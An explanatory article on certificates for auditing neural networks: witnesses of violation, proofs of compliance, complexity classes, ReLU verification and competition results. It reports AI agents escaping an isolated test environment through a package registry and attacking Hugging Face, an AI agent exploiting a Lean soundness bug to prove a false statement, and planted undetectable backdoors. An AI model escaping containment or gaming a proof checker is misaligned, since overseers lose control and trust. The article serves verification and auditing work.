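# Short certificates for auditing learned systems: witnesses of violation and proofs of compliance

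## What a certificate is and what a safety property claims

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a person wrote. Neural networks are the main example. An auditor learns very little about what a trained network will do on an untried input by reading the numbers inside it. Auditors therefore look for evidence about behaviour, preferably evidence that a sceptic can check without trusting whoever supplied it. A certificate is evidence of this kind. It is a finite object that establishes a stated claim about a system and that a simple program can check.

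A certificate about safety is either a witness of violation or a proof of compliance. A witness of violation is one case in which the system breaks a rule, such as an input and the output it produces. A proof of compliance shows that the system never breaks the rule, so it must cover every case and can be far longer than the description of the system itself. Neural network verification and proof complexity (the study of how long proofs must be) address how much longer these proofs must be than witnesses, and for which properties the difference disappears, with help from computability theory, learning theory and cryptography.

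### The auditor, the supplier and the checker

The auditor wants to know whether a claim about the system holds. The supplier of the certificate may be the developer, a hostile outsider or a piece of software. The auditor does not have to trust the supplier, because the auditor runs a checker, a small trusted program that accepts or rejects the certificate.

The idea is older than its use on neural networks. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes certifying algorithms, which return a witness along with each answer, so that a checker can confirm the answer from the input, output and witness without inspecting the program. Its example is the greatest common divisor. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 21 and 15 is 3. The auditor can easily see that 3 divides both numbers, but must also rule out a larger common divisor. The extended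 Euclidean algorithm also returns the multipliers −2 and 3, and −2 × 21 + 3 × 15 = 3. Any number that divides both 21 and 15 must divide the left side, so it also divides 3 and cannot be larger than 3.

This matters for neural networks because the programs that verify them are complicated. A verifier searches for an input on which a network breaks a property, or else concludes that there is none. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) points out that even the best verifiers may contain bugs, that their rounding errors can undermine their conclusions, and that proving the verifier itself correct is typically infeasible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists eight of thirteen competing tools with at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. One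 early-stage tool gave 955 such answers, and the winning tool gave one.

When tools in the same competition disagree, the organisers accept a claim of violation only if the tool making it produces a valid counterexample. A claim of compliance earns points without a proof, though Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Safety as a claim about every case

Write P for the system and w for a case, meaning everything that determines one bounded run. The violation relation Viol(P, w) is true when running P on w produces the specified bad event. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, spell the case out as an input x together with a number of steps s. The step count guarantees that the check finishes: run P on x for s steps and see whether the bad event has happened. "The system is safe" then becomes

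for every case w, Viol(P, w) is false.

Some reasonable demands on a program do not fit this form. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (Chien, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers two standard properties of C programs. The first is that the program never calls a designated error function. A counterexample is a finite run that ends in the call, so this is a safety property in the sense used here. The second is that the program always terminates. A counterexample is an infinite run, and no finite part of it shows by itself that the program will run forever, so termination is not a safety property.

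One w for which Viol(P, w) is true refutes the safety claim, while a passed test shows only that Viol(P, w) is false for the w that the tester tried. Kang and Kim illustrate this with an incident of July 2026, when agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out by chaining several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

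A list of passed tests is a proof in one case, when the auditor knows that the list is complete. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach. This is practical for very small systems. An ordinary computer can run a tiny network with one input on all of the roughly 2.1 billion single-precision numbers between −1 and 1, but with ten such inputs there are more than 10⁹³ combinations. The tests also do not show that the list is complete, so the auditor needs a separate reason to believe that no other input can reach the system.

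### Finding, length and checking

The work of finding a certificate, its length, and the work of checking it are three separate quantities, though people often confuse them. For example, a logical formula with 300 true-or-false variables is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. A certificate of satisfiability is one such assignment, which is 300 bits long. Checking it means substituting the values and evaluating the formula. Finding it may mean searching among 2³⁰⁰ candidates, and nobody knows a method that always does fundamentally better.

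The length of a claim's shortest certificate depends on the claim and the checker. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) defines the proof length of a formula as the size of its shortest proof in a given system, which is fixed even if nobody ever finds that proof. A certificate is short if its length is at most polynomial in the size n of the system and the property, meaning at most nᶜ for some fixed exponent c. Krajíček (2019) notes in *The Cook-Reckhow definition* that nobody has ruled out a proof system in which every logically valid formula has a short proof but the proofs are difficult to find.

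A certificate must be fast to check as well as short. In the theory, fast means polynomial time. Without this requirement, the message "The property holds; repeat the exhaustive search to confirm it" would count as a certificate, even though the checker would have to do all the work again.

Isac and colleagues strip unnecessary steps out of proofs of compliance while the verifier runs. The best version of their method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, on average across their benchmarks, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer to finish. A better search method, by contrast, affects only the work of finding a certificate. Kang and Kim point out that when an AI system proposes exploits or proofs, a better proposer changes the order in which candidates arrive but not how they are checked.

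### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if it accepts certificates only for true claims. It is complete if every true claim has some certificate that it accepts. Each condition is trivial alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The goal is a fast checker that meets both. *Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation* (2025) credits Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow with the insight that soundness, completeness and fast checking are enough for a meaningful notion of proof.

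An incomplete checker may leave the developer of a safe system unable to obtain a certificate, while an unsound one may lead the auditor to certify an unsafe system. Soundness does fail in practice, even in small programs that experts have examined closely. Kang and Kim describe soundness bugs in Lean, a widely used program for checking mathematical proofs. Version 4.32.1 fixed one in the kernel, the core that does the checking, and version 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness issues. An AI agent had used one of these to produce two separate derivations of a false statement.

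Verification researchers also call a *verifier* complete, in a stronger sense. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the team behind one tool describes it as complete for ReLU networks because it always reaches a true or false verdict if it has enough time. Completeness of a checker requires only that an acceptable certificate exists, not that anyone can find it.

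### NP, coNP, Σ1 and Π1

Complexity theorists sort yes/no questions by which answers have short certificates. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a checker can verify quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of truth values makes a formula true. For "(p or q) and (not p or not q)", the assignment p true, q false certifies the "yes". A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. The standard example is tautology, the question of whether a formula is true under every assignment. One assignment that makes the formula false certifies a "no". A "yes" covers all 2ⁿ assignments to n variables, and nobody knows whether every "yes" has a short proof.

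Krajíček gives the general form of an NP claim about an object x: there is some y, of length at most |x|ᶜ, such that a fast check accepts x and y together. If we drop the bound on y's length and require only that the check eventually finish, we get a Σ1 claim ("some finite witness exists"). An example is "this program eventually stops", where the witness is the run itself, which may be astronomically longer than the program. The negation of a Σ1 claim is a Π1 claim ("every case passes"), such as "this program never stops". For a system that may run for any number of steps, the claim that it is unsafe is Σ1, because a finite run showing the bad event is a witness. The claim that it is safe is therefore Π1.

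Turing's 1936 result on halting implies that no checker is both sound and complete for "this program never stops". A true coNP claim, by contrast, always has a proof, because a table of all 2ⁿ assignments is one, and the only question is whether it has a short proof. Kang and Kim still treat the safety of real machines as a Π1 claim, because no defender could check 2ⁿ states any more than infinitely many. Their argument seems right for testing. The distinction matters for proofs, because a safe finite system always has a proof of compliance, though perhaps one too long to write down, while a safe unbounded system may have none in a given theory.

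### ReLU networks and a running example

A feed-forward neural network computes in layers. Each unit multiplies the values in the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a fixed bias, and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU network this function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active when z is at least 0, and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The last layer usually applies no activation function. When the set of active units is fixed, the network is a linear function of its input, so it is linear on each of finitely many regions of the input space.

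A linear input-output property consists of linear inequalities on the inputs, which define where the claim applies, and linear inequalities on the outputs. Isac and colleagues frame verification as a search for an input that meets the input condition and whose output meets a second condition, which describes the bad outputs. "Satisfiable" (SAT) therefore means that the network violates the property, and "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means that it complies, which can confuse newcomers.

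The example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and three ReLU units:

a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(−x)
c = ReLU(a − b)

Consider two properties.

1. c is at most 1/2. Viol is true of an input x in [−1, 1] when c > 1/2.
2. a − c is at most 1/4. Viol is true of an input x in [−1, 1] when a − c > 1/4.

The network always finishes after the same few operations, so a case is an input with no step count. At x = 1/4 the units are a = 1/4, b = 0 and c = 1/4. At x = −1/2 they are a = 0, b = 1/2 and c = 0. Both inputs pass both tests, but the first property is false, and a single well-chosen input is enough to show this. The second property is true, and proving it takes an argument about the whole interval.

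### The specification and the exact system

Every certificate holds only for a particular written specification and the exact system that the checker examined. In neural network verification these are separate files. The specification is usually written in a language called VNN-LIB, and the network is stored in ONNX, a common file format for trained models. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, note that the first version gave users no way to state which kind of numbers they meant. Version 2.0 requires them to declare it, and also lets a specification refer to units inside the network, which the second property above needs because a is not in the last layer. A specification deliberately does not name a particular network file, and its meaning depends on the version of ONNX. They therefore stress that a verification task should record the versions of both VNN-LIB and ONNX, which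 people sometimes omit.

The kind of number matters because computers round. In exact arithmetic 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that double-precision arithmetic, working from left to right, returns 0. The paper argues that existing sound verifiers give guarantees about an idealised full-precision network rather than the network people actually run. Witnesses of violation have the same problem. Kaulen and colleagues saw counterexamples that violated a property on some hardware but not on other hardware.

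Allowing a tolerance does not solve the problem either. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance. But a claim about x in [−1, 1] does not cover x = 1.00005. Ladner and colleagues observe that one tool could prove the original property while another "refuted" it with an input that only the loosened version allowed, and both would count as correct. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software versions and checked each input against the original limits with no tolerance.

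A precise specification can also describe the wrong thing. In the July incident the agents got out through the test environment's package registry, the one component with limited internet access. Kang and Kim report that the tests had treated the registry as a channel for fetching software packages, but the agents could also make the deployed registry send requests to other servers. A proof that nothing could escape the environment as the testers had modelled it would have been valid, but the agents would still have got out.

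## Witnesses of violation for a neural network

The first property of the running example requires that c be at most 1/2 for every input x between −1 and 1. The input x = 1 is a witness of violation, because it gives a = ReLU(1) = 1, b = ReLU(−1) = 0 and c = ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, which is more than 1/2. To check this witness, the auditor confirms that 1 lies in the interval, evaluates the three units and compares c with 1/2. Researchers who verify neural networks usually call such an input a counterexample.

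This witness is short only because the number 1 takes one digit to write. Inputs are real numbers, and most real numbers have no finite description. But whenever a ReLU network violates a linear property, at least one violating input can be written without astronomically many digits. In general, a property could conceivably fail only at inputs that need that many.

### Why a short witness always exists

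Suppose a ReLU network has rational weights and biases, and some real input violates a linear input-output property. Then some rational input also violates it, and the length of that input is at most polynomial in the size of the network and the property.

To prove this, run the network on x* and record one bit per unit for whether the unit is active. Discard x* and keep only the bits. Let zᵢ be the value that enters unit i and yᵢ its output. An active unit satisfies yᵢ = zᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0, and an inactive unit satisfies yᵢ = 0 and zᵢ ≤ 0. These conditions are linear because each zᵢ is a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer plus a bias. Add the property's conditions on the input and the inequalities that describe a bad output. If an output can be bad in several ways, use only the inequalities for one that x* meets. The input x* satisfies the resulting system. Any other input that satisfies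 it is also a violation, because the constraints force each yᵢ to be the value that the network computes.

The remaining step is to find a solution with few digits. Replace a strict condition such as c > 1/2 by c ≥ 1/2 + t, require t ≤ 1, and look for the largest possible t. This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The best t is positive, because x* already achieves a positive one. A linear program like this one reaches its maximum at a corner, where N of the constraints hold with equality if there are N unknowns. (If an unknown has no bounds, write it as the difference of two non-negative unknowns, which guarantees that a corner exists.)

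A corner is therefore the solution of N linear equations in N unknowns. Cramer's rule expresses each coordinate as one N × N determinant divided by another. Suppose the coefficients, after clearing fractions, are integers of at most L bits. Hadamard's inequality bounds a determinant by the product of the lengths of its rows, and each row has length at most √N × 2ᴸ. So the numerator and the denominator each have at most about N(L + ½ log₂ N) bits. With 1,000 unknowns and 32-bit coefficients, each has at most about 37,000 bits, or less than five kilobytes.

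In the running example, suppose the auditor knows that the irrational input 1/√3, about 0.577, violates the first property. At this input, a and c are active and b is inactive, so a = x, b = 0 and c = x. The linear program maximizes t subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1/2 + t. The maximum is t = 1/2, at x = 1.

The supplier can leave the list of active units out of the witness, since the checker only has to run the network on the input. In exact rational arithmetic, each layer adds a limited number of digits to the numbers, so the check stays fast. The supplier could instead provide only the list of active units, and the checker would then solve the linear program itself.

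Verification papers have repeated versions of this argument for about a decade. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, derives it from a 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag. By that theorem, the problem of deciding whether real numbers exist that satisfy a given combination of linear conditions is in NP. Wurm shows that a formula of this kind, of size proportional to the network, can describe the input and all the unit values together. The result therefore covers every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces with rational coefficients, including step functions.

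### Why finding the witness is hard

The proof starts with a violating input, which the auditor does not have. A network with k units has up to 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive units, too many to try when k is large. Another method might avoid trying them all, but if it were always fast, it would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

Wurm's proof uses a network that counts satisfied clauses. A 3-CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause joins three literals by "or" and a literal is a variable or its negation. The network has one input per variable. For a variable p with input z, the first hidden layer computes one value for the literal p and one for its negation:

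value of p = 2 ReLU(z − 1/2) − 2 ReLU(z − 1)
value of not p = 2 ReLU(1/2 − z) − 2 ReLU(−z)

The value of p is 0 up to z = 1/2, rises to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. The value of "not p" is 1 up to z = 0, falls to 0 at z = 1/2 and stays there, so at most one of the two is above zero. For each clause, the second hidden layer adds the values of the three literals and caps the sum at 1. The output M is the total of these capped sums. For n variables and m clauses, the network has 4n + 2m + 1 units, not counting its inputs.

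For the formula (p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r), at the input (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), the literals p and "not q" each have value 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, while q, r and "not p" have value 0. Each clause contributes 0.8, so M = 1.6. The table gives this input and four others. Rounding sends a coordinate above 1/2 to 1 (true) and any other coordinate to 0 (false).

| Input (p, q, r) | First clause | Second clause | M | Clauses satisfied after rounding |
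|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On inputs made of zeros and ones, M equals the number of satisfied clauses. On any other input, M is at most the number of clauses satisfied after rounding. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its literals had value 0 before rounding, so it contributed nothing to M, and every other clause contributes at most 1.

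Some input violates the property "M is at most m − 1/2" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An assignment that satisfies the formula gives M = m, which violates the property. Conversely, if an input gives M > m − 1/2, rounding it gives an assignment that satisfies more than m − 1/2 clauses, and therefore all m, because the number of satisfied clauses is a whole number. For the example formula the limit is 1.5, so (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) is a witness of violation, and it rounds to the satisfying assignment (1, 0, 0). Anyone who can find violations quickly in such networks can therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

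A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other NP question reduces to it. The question "does this ReLU network violate this linear property?" is in NP because violations have short witnesses, and the clause-counting network shows that every other NP question reduces to it. Guy Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017, before Wurm's network appeared. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proofs in 2021 and showed that the problem stays NP-complete even with a single hidden layer.

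The networks do not have to be large. A formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses becomes a network with 3,601 units. But NP-completeness is about the worst case, and many violations are easy to find. Kaulen and colleagues credited the winning tool at the 2025 verification competition VNN-COMP with 1,082 violations on the main set of benchmarks.

The same competition includes 100 networks built from random 3-CNF formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable. The benchmark's designer knows the right verdict for each network in advance, so it tests the verifiers themselves. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains only false properties, with planted counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. One such search is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most increases the violation and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted region.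 A verifier that reports compliance on any SoundnessBench instance probably has a bug.

### Planted violations

An adversary can deliberately make the search for a witness infeasible. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed in 2022 that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the planter can trigger at will. If secure digital signatures exist, an auditor who can only query the clean and backdoored models cannot efficiently find even one input on which the two differ. For certain simple models, including random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. This stronger result assumes that certain problems in cryptography and statistics (continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis) have no efficient solution.

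Suppose that the clean model complies with a safety property and that the planted behaviour breaks it. The two models then differ on every violating input, so an auditor limited to queries cannot efficiently find one, even though such inputs exist and the planter has one. Full access to the weights does not help in the simple models of the stronger result. Anyone can check a witness quickly, so an efficient search that reliably found violations in those models would also be an efficient backdoor detector, and none exists under the assumptions.

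Wurm stresses that neither this result nor a worst-case hardness theorem implies the other. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that one deliberately built family of models defeats every efficient detector, whereas a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy on most instances. (A single run cannot settle the separate question of whether some trigger forces a bad output on *every* input that carries it.) For an auditor, a long search that finds nothing is some evidence that an honestly trained network has no violation, but very little evidence if the supplier had the skill and motive to hide one.

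### Rounding, tolerances and disputed counterexamples

The argument for short witnesses used exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, explain that the standard number formats cannot represent even simple decimals such as 0.1 and 0.2 exactly. Single precision keeps 23 binary digits of a number's fraction, and double precision 52.

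Suppose a network has two inputs and one unit, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the property to check is that y is at most 0.3. In exact arithmetic, the input (0.1, 0.2) complies, with y exactly 0.3. In double precision, the computed sum is about 0.30000000000000004, so the comparison with 0.3 reports a violation. In single precision, the sum rounds to the same number as 0.3 does, so the input complies. Whether (0.1, 0.2) is a counterexample therefore depends on which arithmetic the audited network uses.

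This is why a counterexample that one verifier finds may be spurious, meaning that it does not violate the property when someone else runs the network on it. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) describes tools at the 2021 competition that contradicted each other or returned incorrect counterexamples. When two tools disagree, one of them must have reported a violation, so developers can settle the dispute simply by running the network on the input that tool supplied. If the input violates the property, the tool that reported compliance has a bug. If not, Elsaleh and Katz attribute the error to the tool that reported the violation. This is reasonable, but the property may still not hold, since some other input might violate it.

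VNN-COMP works in much the same way. At the 2025 competition, tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. They had to submit the violating input and the network's output. Some outputs were missing or differed from what the organisers computed, so Kaulen and colleagues discarded all the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running stored networks.

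After some inputs turned out to violate a property on one machine but not on another, the organisers scored the 2025 competition twice, once with zero tolerance and once with a tolerance of one in a million. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the change only swapped fifth and sixth place. The effect on individual verdicts was larger. With the tolerance, the count of incorrect or unsupported answers rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV and from 0 to 2 for PyRAT, and each tool's count of correct compliance verdicts fell by the same amount. The tolerance therefore turned 51 compliance verdicts from these four tools into errors, apparently because it admitted counterexamples that the stated property did not. A fifth tool, SobolBox, lost 382 verdicts in this way. SobolBox reports compliance when sampling and local optimisation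 find no violation, and its developer calls these verdicts unsound.

In 2026 the organisers dropped the tolerance and fixed the software versions. The version can affect more than rounding. Roy and colleagues note that ONNX, the file format for the networks, has no formal definition of what each operation computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date. A network file therefore does not fully determine a function, so a carefully prepared witness includes the name and version of the program that produced the bad output.

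Suppliers can also choose witnesses with larger margins. Both x = 1 and x = 0.5000000001 violate the first property of the running example, but x = 0.5000000001 does so by only one part in ten billion, which single-precision rounding would erase. The linear program that maximises t finds the input with the largest margin among those with the same active units. If that margin is much larger than the rounding error, the witness should still be valid on a different machine.

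### Curved activations, uncertain weights and fixed-width numbers

The argument for short witnesses fails when a network's activation function is not piecewise linear. For example, if a unit outputs the square of its input and the bad event is an output of exactly 2, the only violating inputs are √2 and −√2, neither of which can be written as a ratio of integers.

Even when rational witnesses exist, they can be extremely long to write down. Suppose the inputs u₀, u₁, …, u₃₀ lie between 0 and 1, and the bad event is that u₀ is at most 1/2, each later input is at most the square of the one before, and u₃₀ is above 0. Violations exist, but u₃₀ can be at most 1/2 squared thirty times, which is 2 to the power −2³⁰. Writing u₃₀ as a fraction therefore takes a denominator of more than a billion bits, although the network has only 30 squaring units.

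With the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the checker cannot compute the output exactly even when the input is short, because the function's value at any rational z other than 0 is irrational. The checker can only enclose the output between two fractions and add digits until the violation is clear, and nobody has a polynomial bound on how many digits a deep network might require. Wurm notes that for the usual sigmoid-like activations, finding a violation is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problems that reduce to this one form the class ∃ℝ, which contains NP. Nobody has shown that every problem in ∃ℝ has short certificates.

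Multiplying two unknowns causes the same trouble. Wurm considers faults in a network's stored weights, such as bits flipped by radiation or an attacker. A witness then consists of an input and the altered weights. Because the unknown weights multiply unknown values passing through the network, the problem becomes ∃ℝ-complete (as hard as any problem in the class), even when the units have no activation function.

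These obstacles concern idealised networks that compute with exact real numbers. A sigmoid network running in 32-bit arithmetic takes 32 bits per input coordinate, so any input on which the deployed program violates the property is a short witness, and running the program on that input checks it.

This seems to conflict with a result that Wurm attributes to Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer. For networks with fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic of finite width, they find that verification is PSPACE-complete when the specification is a formula about bit vectors. PSPACE contains every question that a program can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and coNP, and theorists expect it to be larger than both. If every violation had a short witness that was quick to check, the problem would be in NP, so if PSPACE is larger than NP, some violations have no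 such witness. The usual reason in bit-vector logic is that a formula can declare a vector of a billion bits just by writing the number "1,000,000,000", so a single case can be far longer than the problem's description. With an ordinary number format and a specification made of simple comparisons, a witness is still short.

### Language models and agents

A language model's output depends on random numbers as well as its input text. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), a sampling program uses random numbers to pick one, and the process repeats. An agent is a language model that can also call tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and read the replies. A witness of violation for such a system must contain enough information to replay the run.

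In software verification, the established way to handle outside influences is to record them in the witness. Chien and colleagues give a small C program as an example. It sets a to 1 and reads b from outside. While a is at most b, it reads a new a, replaces b with the remainder of b + 1 after division by 3, and reports an error if a + b = 5. Suppose the inputs are 1 and then 3. The loop starts because a and b are both 1. Then a becomes 3, b becomes 2, and the sum is 5. The list "1, 3" is a complete witness because anyone can feed these values back into the program in order and reproduce the error.

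An agent's outside inputs are its context and the tool responses. The context is everything the model had read before the run, including instructions that the user may never have seen. The record should include each tool response word for word, because a web page or file may later change. It should also include the sampling settings, the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices), and the exact version of the weights, since a provider may update a model without changing its name.

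Even a complete record may fail to replay on another machine. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the sampling program picks, and everything after it may diverge. To avoid this, the supplier can include the output itself, and the checker can recompute the probability that the model gave to each token. This does not use the seed, and small numerical differences change the probabilities only slightly. However, it shows how likely the model is to produce the text, not that the model produces it under a particular seed. Most language models give every token some probability above zero, so every text is a possible output unless the sampling program discards unlikely tokens. The specification therefore has to say what counts as a violation, for example a bad output under a stated seed, or a bad output whose probability exceeds a stated limit.

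Similarly, a replay with recorded tool responses shows what the agent does when it receives them, but not that the real tools would ever send them. If the specification covers every possible response, as in the C example, a response that the tester invented is as valid as a real one. If it covers only responses that the real tools can send, the supplier also has to show that the tools could have sent the responses used in the replay.

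Sometimes nobody can replay a run, perhaps because the provider has retired the model or nobody kept the tool responses. The surviving log is not a certificate, since a checker cannot confirm it, but it can still be strong evidence. One real occurrence of the bad event refutes the claim that it never happens, at least for the system as it was that day. The checker must trust whoever kept the log that it is authentic and complete. Cryptographic methods for proving which model produced an output can remove some of the need for that trust.

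An auditor cannot determine from the log whether the current version has the same fault, and a developer cannot use it to confirm a fix. Failing to reproduce the event does not show that the system is free of the fault either. If the event occurs once in 1,000 runs, 100 fresh runs will miss it about 90% of the time.

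## Proofs of compliance and the programs that check them

The second property of the running example requires a − c to be at most 1/4 for every x between −1 and 1. To prove this, a verifier assumes that some x violates the property, writes down the constraints that would then have to hold, and derives a contradiction. The record of this derivation is the proof of compliance. Contradictions among linear constraints are easy to find and even easier to check, but ReLU units are not linear, so the verifier has to handle them first.

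### Replacing each unit with a triangle

Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. Plotted against z, the output y = max(0, z) is a bent line, flat from l to 0 and then rising to the point (u, u). The verifier replaces the bent line with a triangle that contains it:

y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last inequality bounds y above by the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Gokavarapu (*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, 2025) proves that this triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the bent line. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the unit never changes state. The verifier then needs no triangle, because y is exactly z in the first case and exactly 0 in the second.

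Replacing the units in this way is called linear relaxation. Every combination of values the network can produce satisfies the relaxed constraints, so if no violation satisfies them, the network has none. But some combinations the network never produces also satisfy them.

In the running example, the inputs to a, b and c are x, −x and a − b, and all three lie between −1 and 1. The relaxed constraints are:

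a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ (1 + x)/2
b ≥ 0, b ≥ −x, b ≤ (1 − x)/2
c ≥ 0, c ≥ a − b, c ≤ (1 + a − b)/2

Because c ≥ 0, we have a − c ≤ a ≤ (1 + x)/2. Because c ≥ a − b, we also have a − c ≤ b ≤ (1 − x)/2. These two limits average 1/2, so a − c ≤ 1/2. This is the smallest upper bound the relaxation can prove, since x = 0, a = b = 1/2, c = 0 satisfies every constraint and gives a − c = 1/2. This point rules out a proof of the 1/4 bound from the relaxation, but it is not a counterexample to the bound, because at x = 0 the real network gives a = b = c = 0.

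### One split and two leaves

The verifier adds the violation a − c ≥ 1/4 to the constraints and passes them all to a linear programming solver. (Using ≥ where the property has > only admits more cases, so a proof is still valid.) If the solver finds no solution, the network complies. If it finds one that also satisfies the exact ReLU equations, that solution is a counterexample. Here it finds a solution that only the relaxation allows, so the verifier splits the problem on unit a into two cases, one with x ≤ 0 and a = 0, and one with x ≥ 0 and a = x.

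When x ≤ 0, three of the constraints are:

a ≤ 0
−c ≤ 0
c − a ≤ −1/4

Multiplying each of the three inequalities by 1 and adding them cancels the left sides and leaves 0 ≤ −1/4. The multipliers (1, 1, 1) are the Farkas vector for this case.

When x ≥ 0, the old triangle for b still allows x = a = b = 1/3 and c = 0, which gives a − c = 1/3. So the split on a does not finish the job by itself. But the input to b is −x, which can no longer be above 0, so b is inactive and its output is 0. This conclusion is a bound-tightening lemma, a sharper limit on one value that the verifier deduces from the ReLU function. With b ≤ 0 available, the constraints include:

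a − b − c ≤ 0
b ≤ 0
c − a ≤ −1/4

The multipliers (1, 1, 1) again give 0 ≤ −1/4. The complete proof has one split, two leaves and one lemma. Without the lemma, a verifier could also split on b, and the proof would have three leaves.

### Why the tree is a proof

In general, a leaf has a list of linear constraints Av ≤ r on a vector v of unknowns. A Farkas vector is a list w of non-negative multipliers for which wᵀA = 0 and wᵀr < 0. It certifies that the leaf has no solution, because if some v satisfied all the constraints, multiplying them by w and adding them would give 0 ≤ wᵀr, which contradicts wᵀr < 0. Conversely, by the Farkas lemma, every leaf without a solution has such a w. Gokavarapu shows that with d unknowns, w never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers. The certificate for a single leaf is therefore short, but the whole proof can be long because k units can produce up to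 2ᵏ leaves (the next section covers when this is unavoidable).

The leaves cover every case because a ReLU unit is always either active or inactive, so any violation in a parent case is also a violation in one of its two children. If no leaf has a violation, then neither does the root. The checker walks down the tree, confirms that each split uses a ReLU unit of the network, and tests the multipliers at each leaf. It does no searching, and how the verifier chose the splits does not matter.

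A Farkas vector alone cannot prove a lemma, because the step from −x ≤ 0 to b ≤ 0 is not linear. The lemma's entry in the proof therefore contains the known bound, a vector that derives the known bound from the linear constraints, and the ReLU rule that derives the new bound from the known one. A lemma may also rely on earlier lemmas. Verifiers use lemmas heavily because a lemma that fixes a unit as active or inactive removes the need to split on that unit.

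Marabou, the verifier that Isac and colleagues used, stores these vectors in a slightly different form. It writes the network as equations and gives every variable a lower and an upper bound. A vector has one multiplier per equation, positive or negative. The checker multiplies the equations by these numbers and adds them up. Any solution must make the sum 0, so if the largest value the sum can have within the bounds is below 0, the case is impossible. For the leaf with x ≤ 0, the single equation a − c − y = 0, where y stands for a − c, is enough to show this. Since a ≤ 0, c ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1/4, its left side is at most −1/4.

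### How large the proofs are

The experiments of Isac and colleagues include ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of 45 small networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and 300 ReLU units in six layers. Checking four properties on each network gives 180 queries. Marabou was limited to five hours and 16 gigabytes of memory per query.

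They measured a proof's size by counting one vector for each leaf and one for each lemma. On the 82 compliant queries that every version of their method solved, the original proofs averaged 302,021 vectors. Each vector has a multiplier for each of about 600 equations, though many multipliers are zero. An average proof could therefore contain up to about 180 million numbers. A witness of violation for one of these networks is five numbers, or 20 bytes in single precision.

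Even this understates the size of the original proofs, because the average leaves out the hardest queries. Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 while storing proofs.

The other benchmark with larger networks is a set of image classifiers called CORA. Isac and colleagues used one network from it, a handwritten-digit classifier with seven layers of 250 ReLU units. Each of their 189 queries tests whether small changes to one image can make the network prefer one particular wrong digit. The table compares the original proofs with proofs shortened in three ways. Sizes and times are averages over the queries that every version solved.

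| | Original | Unused lemmas removed | Also trimmed, greedy order | Also trimmed, global order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ACAS Xu** | | | | |
| Vectors per proof | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 | 53,145 |
| Verifier time (seconds) | 266 | 300 | 295 | 288 |
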